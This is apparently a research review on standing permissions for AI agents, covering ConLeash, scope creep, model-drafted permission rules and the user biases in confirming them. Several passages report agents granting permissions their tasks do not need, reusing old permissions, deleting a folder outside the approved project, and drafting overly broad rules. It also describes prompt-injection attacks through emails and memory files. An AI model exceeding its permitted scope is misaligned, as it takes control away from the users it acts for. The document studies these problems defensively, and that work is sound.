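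| Later call | How it compares with the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/project/src/lib/dates.py` | Same folder, ordinary data, reading only | Runs |
| Read `/project/src/main.py` | Outside the chosen folder | Prompt |
| Read `/project/src/lib/.env`, which holds passwords | Sensitive data | Prompt |
| Delete `/project/src/lib/utils.py` | Deletes, and the rule allows only reading | Prompt |

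A tool-level "always allow" for reading files would have let all three reads run. ConLeash lets the user lower $q(S)$ along the dimension that causes the repetitive prompts while adding little to $u(S)$ along other dimensions.

Li and colleagues also describe the ideal generalization as the smallest set of rules that would have decided every past call in the same way. Approvals for `main.py` and `utils.py` would then merge into one for their folder. But this criterion can't settle the scope, because past approvals don't show what the user would have refused. If a user has approved two reads and never refused anything, a single rule that allows every effect on every local file fits the history as well as a rule for the folder does, and the set is just as small. ConLeash avoids the problem in practice by generating a few candidates and letting the user choose.

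The scopes it offers are still partly drafted by a language model. Claude Sonnet 4 assigns the four labels to each call, and fixed program code then compares boundaries and makes the decision. If the model labels a file of passwords as ordinary data, the outcome will be wrong even though the comparison is exact. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and state their guarantee only relative to the labels. Labelling is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call while the comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds, though they expect preparing and storing labels in advance to remove most of the delay.

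The method suits tools whose inputs, such as a file path or an email address, show what the call will do. It helps less with `npm test`, because the only accurate label for that command's effect is "execute". ConLeash treats the output of any executed program as sensitive because it can't determine what data the program accessed. This adds caution about how the output is used later, but it doesn't narrow the approval to run the command.

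### What the tests of ConLeash measured

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 traces, scripted sequences of 2 to 19 tool calls. A language model wrote them from descriptions of 13 real tool servers, and the researchers reviewed them. In 203 traces every call stays inside an approved boundary, in 640 a call crosses one, and in 141 a call breaks a prohibition the user stated. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps and flagged all 1,440 calls that crossed a boundary. It got every step right in 96.1% of traces that used one server and 82.6% of those that used several.

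Most errors were of two kinds. In some, the model labelled a tool more strictly the second time than the first, which caused a needless prompt. In others, the prohibition needed a distinction that ConLeash can't express. For example, it can't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it can't distinguish internal from external email domains.

Li and colleagues measured the 98.2% against correct answers they obtained by simulating ConLeash's own procedure on the traces. The score is therefore good evidence that the model labels calls consistently and that the code does what its designers intended, but it isn't evidence that the boundaries are where users would want them.

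For the other test, six developers at two companies supplied 50 real work sessions with GitHub's Copilot agent, containing 1,435 tool calls. Li and colleagues found 291 boundary crossings in the sessions and replayed them through several permission systems. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291, or 95.5%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each call, caught 6. Tool-level "always allow" caught none because it never prompts the user again after the first approval.

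In one session, the agent had been working in the folder `projectA`, then deleted a folder in `projectB`. Auto mode allowed this as a local file operation. ConLeash flagged it because the user's earlier approval covered only `projectA`. A standing permission ought to catch this sort of mistake, which a checker that looks only for inherently dangerous commands will tend to miss.

The comparison is heavily biased toward ConLeash because the researchers labelled the crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode's rules don't depend on what the user approved earlier, and Li and colleagues themselves describe the two systems as complementary.

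The 291 boundary crossings make up one call in five, and if each one triggered a prompt, a developer would see about six prompts per session. The developers would presumably have approved many of these crossings, since they occurred in ordinary working sessions, but the study didn't ask them. The replay is therefore better evidence about $q(S)$, the number of prompts, than about $u(S)$, the number of actions a user would have refused.

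### Approvals add up

A user judges each approval separately, but the agent can use all of them together. If the user has accepted scopes $S_1, \dots, S_n$, the permitted set is

$$P_n = S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_n,$$

and it never shrinks unless a rule expires or someone revokes one. Wang and colleagues call this "scope creep". In their survey of 21 agent products, boundaries that users could widen but not narrow were the most common arrangement, and only two products supported any form of narrowing. That count seems strict, because users of Codex and Claude Code can delete saved rules by hand. Wang and colleagues also state that users rarely do this sort of thing. It is plausible, but their survey relied on documentation and incident reports, not on records of what users did.

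All three also worked on ConLeash, so the diagnosis and the proposed remedy come from the same group. Others have made the same diagnosis. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, finds many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

Adding up the risks of the separate rules can underestimate the total, because one permission can make another more dangerous. An agent that can read private files but can't send anything is fairly safe, and so is one that can send email but can't read private files, but an agent with both permissions can leak the files. A user who accepts the email rule on Thursday may not remember accepting the file rule on Monday, and Thursday's prompt shows only the email rule.

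How fast permissions accumulate depends heavily on how wide each rule is. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after 64 harmless tasks, the share of new actions that no longer triggered a prompt was 100% with rules for a whole tool, 84% with rules for a program's name, 12% with prefix rules and 11% with rules for exact commands. The 11% figure comes from OpenCode. According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode's saved rules are wider than exact commands, which may explain why the last two figures are so close.

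Prefix rules kept the permitted set small, but after 64 tasks the user would still have faced 88% of the prompts. The tasks came from a varied benchmark, so a developer who repeats similar work in one project would probably avoid more prompts.

#### Width and duration are separate problems

Even a permission that covers only what the agent needs becomes unnecessary once the agent has finished using it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to distinguish permissions held too long from permissions that are too broad. An agent has to read a file, change a configuration and send a message, and each step needs one permission. The table counts the permissions the agent holds at each step but doesn't need for that step.

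| When the agent gets and loses permissions | Reading | Configuring | Messaging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets all three at the start and keeps them | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets each when first needed and keeps it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gets each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when it is needed cuts the excess from six to three. The remaining three are leftovers, with the permission to read lasting two steps too long and the permission to configure lasting one. Only expiry or revocation removes those. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 longer workflows, where the leftover excess averaged 13 whether agents got their permissions at the start or on demand. They wrote the workflows themselves, and the agent with no excess relied on an answer key listing what each step needed, so the study demonstrates the distinction between granting permissions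 too early and keeping them too long, but doesn't measure how common the problem is.

A real system needs some other signal that a permission is no longer needed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built such a system for coding agents. In one task, the agent has to carry a change from one file into another. It gets access to the second file when it asks, edits it, and loses access once the tests pass. Santos-Grueiro compared this with a system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, the revoking system refused all 10 attempts and the other system allowed all 10.

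The tasks were small and controlled, but the results suggest that revoking a permission promptly can have little downside. The difficulty is that someone had to specify beforehand which extra permissions the agent could get and which event would end each one. The drafter therefore has to propose when a permission ends as well as what it covers.

A time limit is easier to write but only loosely connected to the user's purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a permission may outlast the task or expire halfway through it. Even so, "until tonight" would be much better than "forever" for many rules. ConLeash can't express such a limit, and the rules that Codex saves don't expire.

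#### When the surroundings change

A rule may also outlast the conditions that made it reasonable. Suppose a developer approves `npm run deploy` for a hobby website, where it publishes a test page. In their employer's project, the same command may replace the version customers use. Codex applies saved rules in every project, so the developer's estimate of $u(S)$ would have to include projects that don't exist yet. Claude Code's project-level rules avoid this particular problem.

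Limiting a rule to a project controls where the rule is active but not, as Li and colleagues note, what the tool can reach. A user who gives a search tool standing permission while working in `/project/sales/` has also allowed it to search `/home/` from there.

Michael and Roesner found that new sessions in Claude Cowork start without the permissions of earlier ones, but that an old session keeps its permissions when the user reopens it. They also describe two research systems that turn a user's decisions into lasting policy with no way to prevent or undo the change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases like these, in which a permission came to apply for longer or more widely although the user granted nothing new.

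The agent may change too. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an old authorization should remain valid after an update to the model, its memory or the software around it. One reason to doubt it is that $u(S)$ in the cost formula depends on what the agent tends to attempt as well as on what the rule permits. A rule for `git push` may have been reasonable with a model that never force-pushed, but after an update it applies to a model whose behavior the user hasn't seen.

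## How good are the permission rules that models draft?

Suppose a model proposes a standing rule that allows `git push`, but the user would have wanted to be asked before any force push. This can happen for three reasons. The model may have wrongly assumed that the user doesn't mind force pushes. It may have overlooked that the prefix `git push` also matches `git push --force`. Or it may have understood both and still proposed the broad rule, because its instructions or training favor finishing tasks without interruption.

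Each mistake changes how a model weighs prompts against harm differently. If the model misreads the user, it is wrong about which actions are unwanted or how much harm they do. If it misjudges coverage, it is wrong about how many prompts its rule will leave and how many unwanted actions the rule will allow. If it favors breadth, it gives prompts too much weight relative to harm.

The proposed rule is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better information about the user helps only if the model misread the user. Code that lists examples of what the rule matches would help if the model misjudged the rule's coverage, and new instructions or a different drafter might help if the model prefers broad rules. To tell these mistakes apart, a researcher could ask the model whether the user would approve a forced upload and whether the rule matches one. If the model answers both correctly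 and still proposes the rule, a preference for broad rules becomes the more likely explanation. Most of the evidence so far comes from related tasks, in which a model predicts a single decision, labels a tool or answers a permission pop-up.

### Predicting what a user would allow

The most detailed test of whether a model can infer a user's preferences concerns personal data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking a flight. They could choose to share the data always, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. In five questions, the agent also requested data that the task didn't need.

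The researchers then built a model to predict these choices. It combines a language model, which is given some of the person's earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, a statistical method that uses the decisions of people who chose similarly. With no history for the person, it was right 66.9% of the time. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%. Keeping only the more confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left some requests undecided.

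An accuracy of 85% means about three mistakes in 20 decisions. That may be tolerable when each mistake affects only one request, but a mistake in a standing rule repeats every time the rule matches. Accuracy was higher for confident predictions, which suggests that a drafter should propose a rule only when the evidence is strong and otherwise ask about the single action.

The score also measures agreement with people's choices, which aren't always good. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97% of participants shared data that a task didn't need at least once. When participants wrongly thought such data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model could therefore learn a user's habits perfectly and still propose rules that are too broad. The researchers say that, except in their analysis of these mistakes, they used only requests for data the task needed, so the accuracy figures probably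 don't apply to requests an agent should never have made.

Their results are more directly useful for deciding how broad a rule can be. In entertainment and smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, so a rule for the whole domain would suit most of them. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% were that consistent. Participants planning a trip chose "always share" for 44% of calendar requests but only 18% of requests involving cloud storage, because the agent was using the storage to fetch documents such as passport scans. A single rule for "travel data" would treat both kinds of request the same way, although many people would not.

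A model that drafts permission rules most needs to know about the user when reasonable people would disagree. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compares people's choices about smartphone permissions with those a language model makes from their written privacy statements. It sorts requests into essential ones, which people should normally allow, sensitive ones, which they should normally deny, and discretionary ones. A model can get many of the essential and sensitive requests right without knowing anything about the user, so its average score may be high even if it does poorly on the discretionary ones.

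Past approvals can also mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they watched an agent depended partly on time and fatigue. Someone who approves six messages in a row may want a standing permission for messages, or may have stopped reading the prompts. A model can't distinguish these cases from the approvals alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan suggests that the system could offer an "allow" rule for a recipient after repeated approvals. This is attractive but has the same problem, although a misreading would do limited damage because the rule would cover only that recipient.

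### Turning one decision into a rule

Predicting the next decision is easier than writing a rule for all later ones. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. It tests six "permission assistants" in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's account of the results, a rule that suited the original case did not always suit a later one.

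An example from the same work shows why this happens. Someone emails an agent and asks it to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and Brigham and colleagues point out that the right action may depend on context that only the user has. If the user recognizes a cousin and says yes, a rule that allows "sharing family events with relatives who ask" would fit that decision. But it would fail with the next sender who merely claimed to be a relative, because the rule doesn't include what the user knew about the cousin.

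Across the six designs, Brigham and colleagues found that input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, that help from a model could reduce the user's effort, and that no design was best everywhere. These findings depend on how the simulated users behave. Simulated users are good for exposing a design that fails when users get tired, but they can't establish how often real people would notice a bad rule.

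A more cautious way to generalize is to ask whether an earlier decision logically entails the new one. Approvals extend to narrower requests. If a user agreed to give a delivery company their full home address, the company may also have the name of their city, but this doesn't imply that another company may have it or that the delivery company may have their phone number. Refusals extend to wider requests, so a user who refused to give the company their city has also refused to give it their full address.

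Logic alone can't determine that a city is part of an address, so a combined system can use a language model to relate the two requests and fixed rules to draw the conclusion. On public data-sharing datasets, this combination has been better at recognizing requests that users would approve than a language model working from examples of their earlier decisions. It also gives a reason that a person can check, which a statistical prediction mostly doesn't. But it can't reach a conclusion when the new request concerns an unrelated kind of data. Wu and colleagues' predictor can still guess in that case, though it will sometimes be wrong.

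Strict entailment would also rule out most of the standing permissions that coding agents propose. Approval for `git push origin fix-login` doesn't entail approval for every `git push`. A model that drafts a broader rule goes beyond what the user has agreed to, so the quality of the draft depends on how good its other evidence is.

Models can draft permission rules well when they have enough evidence. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tested them on access logs, which record the requests that an organization granted and denied. In each test, the model had to recover the nine rules behind those decisions. In five runs on logs from a general IT setting, it recovered seven to nine rules, counting close matches, and its rules wrongly granted less than 1% of the denied requests that the researchers had held back. Another method, which generalizes from individual cases, recovered two to six rules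 and wrongly granted 5% to 15% of those requests.

The model was less consistent on logs from financial services, where it recovered between five and nine rules. When the researchers added candidate rules from a method that doesn't use a language model, the number recovered rose to eight or nine.

In one run, the model recovered eight rules exactly but missed the ninth, because nothing in the log distinguished the true rule from a more general one. Both rules covered the same 54 approved requests, but the general rule also let through one request that the organization had denied. Better reasoning wouldn't have helped, because the log lacked the refusal that would have ruled out the general rule. A personal agent usually has much less evidence than 54 approvals and a supply of refusals, and may be drafting a rule from a single "yes".

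### Judging what a rule covers

A model can know what the user wants and still write a rule that does something else. Yan's work tests this directly. In the system it describes, users write rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", and a model decides which tools have those consequences. If the model fails to recognize that a tool deletes files, even a clearly worded rule won't cover that tool.

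Yan collected 538 tools from 36 tool servers and had three people label 120 of them by what the tools can do, such as reading, sending, spending or deleting. The three agreed closely. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same 120 tools from their names, descriptions and lists of inputs. Its complete set of labels matched the people's for 69.0% of the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, or 90.0% if missing or extra secondary labels are ignored. Across all 120 tools, the model got the complete set right for 72.5%, clearly better than the 43.3% for a keyword search.

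The model was also inconsistent on ambiguous tools. Yan had it label ten ambiguous tools and ten clear ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ambiguous ones got different action labels in different runs. Yan's system saves its labels, so a tool wouldn't be blocked in one call and allowed in the next, but two people who write the same rule could get different protection.

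Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The fallback helped little because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. Yan concludes that the labeller is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own".

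The 14% probably overstates the problem for ordinary tools, since Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. But none of the descriptions were written to deceive the model. The labels also apply to a whole tool, so a tool that can read or delete a record is treated the same whichever it is about to do.

A model did better at translating a written policy into formal rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* describes a system that uses a language model to turn plain-language access policies into Rego, a programming language for access rules. The code compiled for 95.3% of the policies the system accepted. It passed 82.2% of the tests checking that permitted requests go through and 98.9% of the tests checking that forbidden requests are blocked, so its mistakes mostly made the rules too narrow.

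That is the safer direction, though the negative score is easier to achieve than it looks, because a policy that refused everything would pass every negative test. The system also generates its own tests, so if the model misunderstood the original policy, it could write a wrong rule and a wrong test that the rule would pass.

Even a correctly translated rule can mislead the user if it overlaps with other rules. In *AC4A*, a user can ask in plain language for the agent to see their July calendar, and a model turns this into a formal permission for the user to review or modify. Because the user names the month, the model has less to guess than a coding agent that starts from one command. But if another permission also covers July, deleting this one won't revoke the access, and the user has to keep track of that. Judging a proposed rule's effect therefore requires checking the existing rules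 too, which fixed program code can do more reliably than a model.

### Favoring breadth

The evidence that agents accept more access than their tasks require is fairly direct. The evidence about why they do it is weaker.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone by tapping the screen. In one task, the user asks for a morning alarm. During the task, the Clock app requests microphone access so that the user can stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without it, so the agent should refuse or ask the user. If the agent taps "Allow", the app keeps microphone access until someone revokes it. The agent would then have accepted a standing permission whose scope the app chose, rather than drafting a rule itself.

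The researchers inserted pop-ups like this at the third step of 67 tasks in five apps. They ran each task with four kinds of request: one that the task needed, one that offered a minor convenience, one that had little to do with the task, and one that carried an excessive privacy risk. Testing four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, took 1,072 trials. Three outside experts checked the scenarios and agreed on whether to allow a request in about 96% of comparisons. All the models granted some permissions in the controlled comparisons, but their decisions depended heavily on things other than the permission itself.

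In one of these comparisons, every pop-up showed the same permission request and justification. The researchers changed only the task and the name of the requesting app.

| Task | App named in the pop-up | Times the agents tapped "Allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Calendar | 26 of 32 |
| Calendar | PiMusic, a music player | 0 of 32 |
| PiMusic | Calendar | 9 of 32 |
| PiMusic | PiMusic | 12 of 32 |

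These results count against the simplest version of the breadth explanation, that the agents only wanted the pop-up out of the way, because they refused PiMusic every time during the calendar task. They seem to have been judging whether the request fitted their task, though often badly. The models also differed a lot. Gemini granted Calendar's request in all eight trials of each task, while GPT-5 granted it in six of eight during the calendar task and never during the music task.

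The researchers also tried two additions to the agents' instructions, one short and one more structured, to make them more careful. These reduced unnecessary grants in some models but not reliably in all of them, and sometimes made the agents refuse necessary permissions. In the scenarios, for example, an alarm never goes off if its app can't send notifications. Later tests with worked examples and a checking step had similarly mixed results. Telling a model to grant less isn't enough, because a model that can't distinguish necessary permissions from unnecessary ones will also refuse some that are needed.

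*"Allow" to Achieve* attributes the excess partly to a drive to complete tasks but does not claim a single root cause. That caution seems right, because an agent that misreads what its user wants would behave in some of the same ways. For example, an agent that accepts the microphone request may have concluded that its user would like voice control. Newer models may do better or worse than the four in the study.

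Codex's instruction to spare the user repeat prompts probably makes some drafts wider, but measuring this would require drafts from the same model with and without that instruction. Few of the rules that models wrote in the log and translation tests were too wide, which may be partly because the models had no task of their own to finish. But those models also had better evidence about what the rules should be, so the comparison can't show how much the pressure to finish a task matters.

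### Having a separate model write the rules

If the acting model has a conflict of interest, another model can draft the rules before anything untrustworthy can influence it. *Contextual Agent Security* proposes this approach under the name Conseca. Conseca generates a policy for each case as it comes up, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Deleting emails, for example, may be fine when a user wants to clear junk from a personal account but a serious mistake in a work account.

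For a request to clear out junk mail, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A separate model receives the user's request and context that the system trusts, but not the contents of incoming emails.
2. It writes a policy for this task, which might allow deleting messages in the junk folder and forbid sending any.
3. The acting model starts work and reads the emails.
4. Program code compares each action with the policy and blocks those that break it.

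If one of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords, the acting model may follow them, but the policy already forbids sending. The drafter never saw the email, so those instructions couldn't have led it to write a wider rule. The drafter also has no incentive to avoid permission prompts, unless its own instructions reward that. Progent, another research system, also generates rules about tools and their inputs, which fixed program code enforces. Michael and Roesner note that its rules can also specify one of three responses when an action breaks the policy.

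This protects well against prompt injection and partly against the conflict of interest, but it does little about the other two mistakes. A separate model can also misread the user or misjudge coverage, and it may be more likely to do so because it knows less about the work. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix, and the agent discovers halfway through that it needs to install a library. A policy written at the start either allows installations in case they are needed, which makes it broad, or blocks this one. Updating the policy halfway through solves that problem, but the reason for the update may come from a file that an attacker wrote.

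It is also hard to keep attackers' text out of what the drafter reads. Michael and Roesner note that models that write enforcement code remain open to prompt injection, and that protecting them is especially difficult when they take arbitrary user requests as input. A user may unknowingly paste an attacker's text into a request. *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study listed under the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, found that instructions planted in an agent's memory files could be used to attack later sessions as well as the current one. A drafter that consults those files to learn the user's preferences would also read the planted instructions.

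Standing permissions make these limits more serious. A policy for one task can be narrow because the drafter knows the task, and a mistake in it lasts only as long as the task. A rule for future sessions has to fit tasks that neither the drafter nor the user has seen. The drafter could avoid much of this risk by writing a new, short-lived rule each time. But if the user has to confirm every new rule, that would give up most of the benefit of a standing permission.

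A separate model also lacks information that only the user has. In the family reunion case, a second model that has never read the suspicious email still has no information about who the user's cousins are. It can write a strict rule and cause more prompts, write a loose one and risk a leak, or ask the user.

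## How do anchoring, defaults and automation bias act on the person who confirms?

Most prompts show the user a draft scope before the user has formed a view, so the scope they confirm may not reflect their own judgment. Psychologists have described three effects that could matter. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or draft on a later judgment. The default effect is the tendency to end up with the option that is preselected or that applies if one does nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag.

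Suppose a model proposes a standing permission for all `git` commands, and the user, without a proposal, would have allowed only `git push origin fix-login`. With anchoring, the user narrows the rule to `git push` and thinks this is strict. With the default effect, the user presses Enter because the rule is already selected. With automation bias, the user notices that the rule is broad but assumes the model had a reason, or doesn't consider force pushes because the prompt didn't mention them.

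The classic experiments involved numbers, organ donation and medical images, so applying their findings to permission rules is an inference. It seems reasonable, but it is stronger for some predictions than for others.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10 and 45 among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

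Their explanation was that people start from the first value and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. One can express the size of the pull as the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their starting points:

$$\frac{45-25}{65-10} \approx 0.36.$$

A result of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and 1 would mean that they made the same adjustment from either starting point. So a number that everyone could see was arbitrary still had about a third of the largest effect one would expect.

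People can also create their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise their estimate enough from that result.

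This kind of anchoring could affect how users judge the risk of a standing permission. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong, because they start from the small chance that any particular one will. In an experiment they cite, people could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred a simple bet with a 50% chance. Now suppose a rule allows 200 commands, and each has a 0.5% chance of being one the user would have refused. The chance that at least one is unwanted is

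$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

The prompt shows one command, but the rule covers hundreds. A user who starts from that one command, half a percent of what the rule covers, will probably guess that the rule covers far less than it does, even if the draft came from a neutral source.

#### Anchoring on an AI's answer

More recent experiments use advice from an AI instead of a wheel. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts make an assessment on their own and another with an AI's suggestion. It measured how far they moved:

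$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{own first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{own first answer}}.$$

On average, the experts moved about halfway (0.51) from their own view to the AI's. They moved toward the AI's view both when this improved their answer and when it made it worse.

A weight of one half may be reasonable, because when two equally good judges disagree, the average of their answers is often better than either. But the pathologists had formed a view before they saw the AI's. A programmer who sees a proposed scope in an approval prompt usually has no earlier view to weigh against it, so the proposal may well influence them more.

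An AI's answer can also affect whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants were free to decline a question. Making AI advice available nearly stopped them from declining. In one version, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, but these stakes didn't significantly increase how often they declined. Advice nearly doubled their confidence.

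Allowing the current action and leaving later ones undecided is the closest an approval prompt comes to an "I don't know" option. If the result carries over, offering a drafted rule will lead some people to create a standing permission when they would otherwise have put off the decision. This could happen even when the draft is narrow.

#### What anchoring predicts for edited rules

Anchoring predicts that edited scopes will stay near the draft, so a broad draft will produce broad rules even among people who change it. In the earlier example, a rule for all of `git` covered 200 expected commands, `git push` covered 110, and the exact upload covered 10. Take the user who would have allowed only the exact upload. If they give the `git` draft a weight of one half, they will be comfortable with a rule that covers about

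$$0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 10 = 105$$

commands. The nearest available rule is `git push`. The user has made a meaningful edit and removed almost half of what the model proposed, but has still approved eleven times as many commands as they would have without the draft. A high rate of meaningful edits is therefore weak evidence that users control the scope. One would also need to know what they would have written alone.

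The arithmetic treats a scope as a quantity, which is only partly right. Someone who has lost work to a forced upload won't agree to some forced uploads just because a draft included them. Anchoring should matter most when the user has only a vague sense of how much to allow and no particular action they want to prevent.

### Defaults

In the best-known experiment on defaults, from 2003, 161 people answered an online question about organ donation. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were donors unless they opted out, another imagined a state where residents had to opt in, and a third had to choose without a default. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default.

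Participants could change the default with one click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point difference. Compared with having no default, making donation the default barely changed what people chose, while the opposite default kept many people from choosing to donate when they otherwise would have. A study of proposed scopes would need a similar comparison group, in which people write or choose a rule without seeing a draft.

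#### Three causes

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, distinguish three reasons why people keep a default:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes less work than changing it. In Codex's terminal menu, accepting a proposed rule took one choice, while narrowing it meant editing a file by hand.
- **Implied recommendation.** People take the default as a sign of what the designer thinks they should do. A user may assume that a coding tool wouldn't offer to save a dangerous rule.
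- **Reference point.** People treat the default as what they already have and compare alternatives with it. Because losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, a narrower rule may look like giving up convenience, even though the user hasn't accepted the broad rule yet.

A user may accept the agent's proposed scope because editing it takes effort or because they treat it as a recommendation, and these causes call for different designs. An easier editor would reduce the effort but do little about the recommendation's influence. A user who distrusts the tool may ignore its recommendation but still not bother to edit a file.

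Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to compare choices where people had to opt out with choices where they had to opt in. On average, opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points. With a difference that size, if 30% of users saved a rule when "just once" was preselected, roughly 57% would save it when the rule was preselected.

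The effects varied widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two went the other way. Defaults worked better when they seemed to recommend an option or reflect the status quo. The effort needed to change the default made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into this. Two trained coders had to judge the causes from each study's description, and few of the studies made the default much harder to change.

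Other evidence suggests that effort does matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.14 to 1.19, in five results where researchers made an option less convenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

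#### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any options. Researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 results put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Critics replied that the published studies give a distorted picture because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published (publication bias).

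*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated that correcting for publication bias reduces the average effect to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reported that the average effect of attempts to change behavior without payment also disappears after correction.

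Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that both the original average and these corrected ones combine very different things. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* replied that the variation between studies is an important issue, and Maier and colleagues had already noted that some nudges might work even if the average is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and were never published. The same data would also fit if most nudges did almost nothing, a few had large effects, and hardly any backfired. The article calculates that even in the critics' models, the nudges with positive effects have an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44.

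The point about symmetry is a good one, but the averages of 0.26 and 0.44 are less informative than they appear, because the positive half of any bell curve centered on zero has an average above zero. A designer can't use the calculation to predict whether a new nudge will land in the positive half.

The evidence for defaults survives this dispute better than the evidence for nudges in general. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23. Jachimowicz and colleagues had also tested for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects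 were missing, though they caution that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

Defaults probably have a real effect, but the 27-point average may be too high, and the effect of any particular default is hard to predict. *The Limits of Defaults* also notes that newer research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did.

#### What defaults predict for proposed rules

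The simplest prediction is that users will keep whatever rule the agent proposes. This seems likely for the text of the rule, since most users have no settled opinion on whether it should end after two words or three. *The Limits of Defaults* and the research on nudges give less reason to expect this where users do have an opinion. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were told about the nudge or whether they decided quickly or deliberately.

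A prompt can also contain defaults that work in opposite directions. In December 2025, Codex's menu preselected a plain "yes", which discouraged standing permissions. But if a user moved down to "don't ask again", the proposed prefix was the default scope. Once saved, the rule stayed in force by default until someone removed it. A menu with a cautious first default could therefore still leave users with scopes they never chose.

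### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where pilots and other operators rely on automated warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people act on wrong advice from an automated system, which researchers call an error of commission, and overlook problems the system fails to flag, which is an error of omission. A user makes the first error by approving a rule for `python3` because the model proposed it, and the second by approving `git push` and overlooking forced uploads because they weren't in the prompt.

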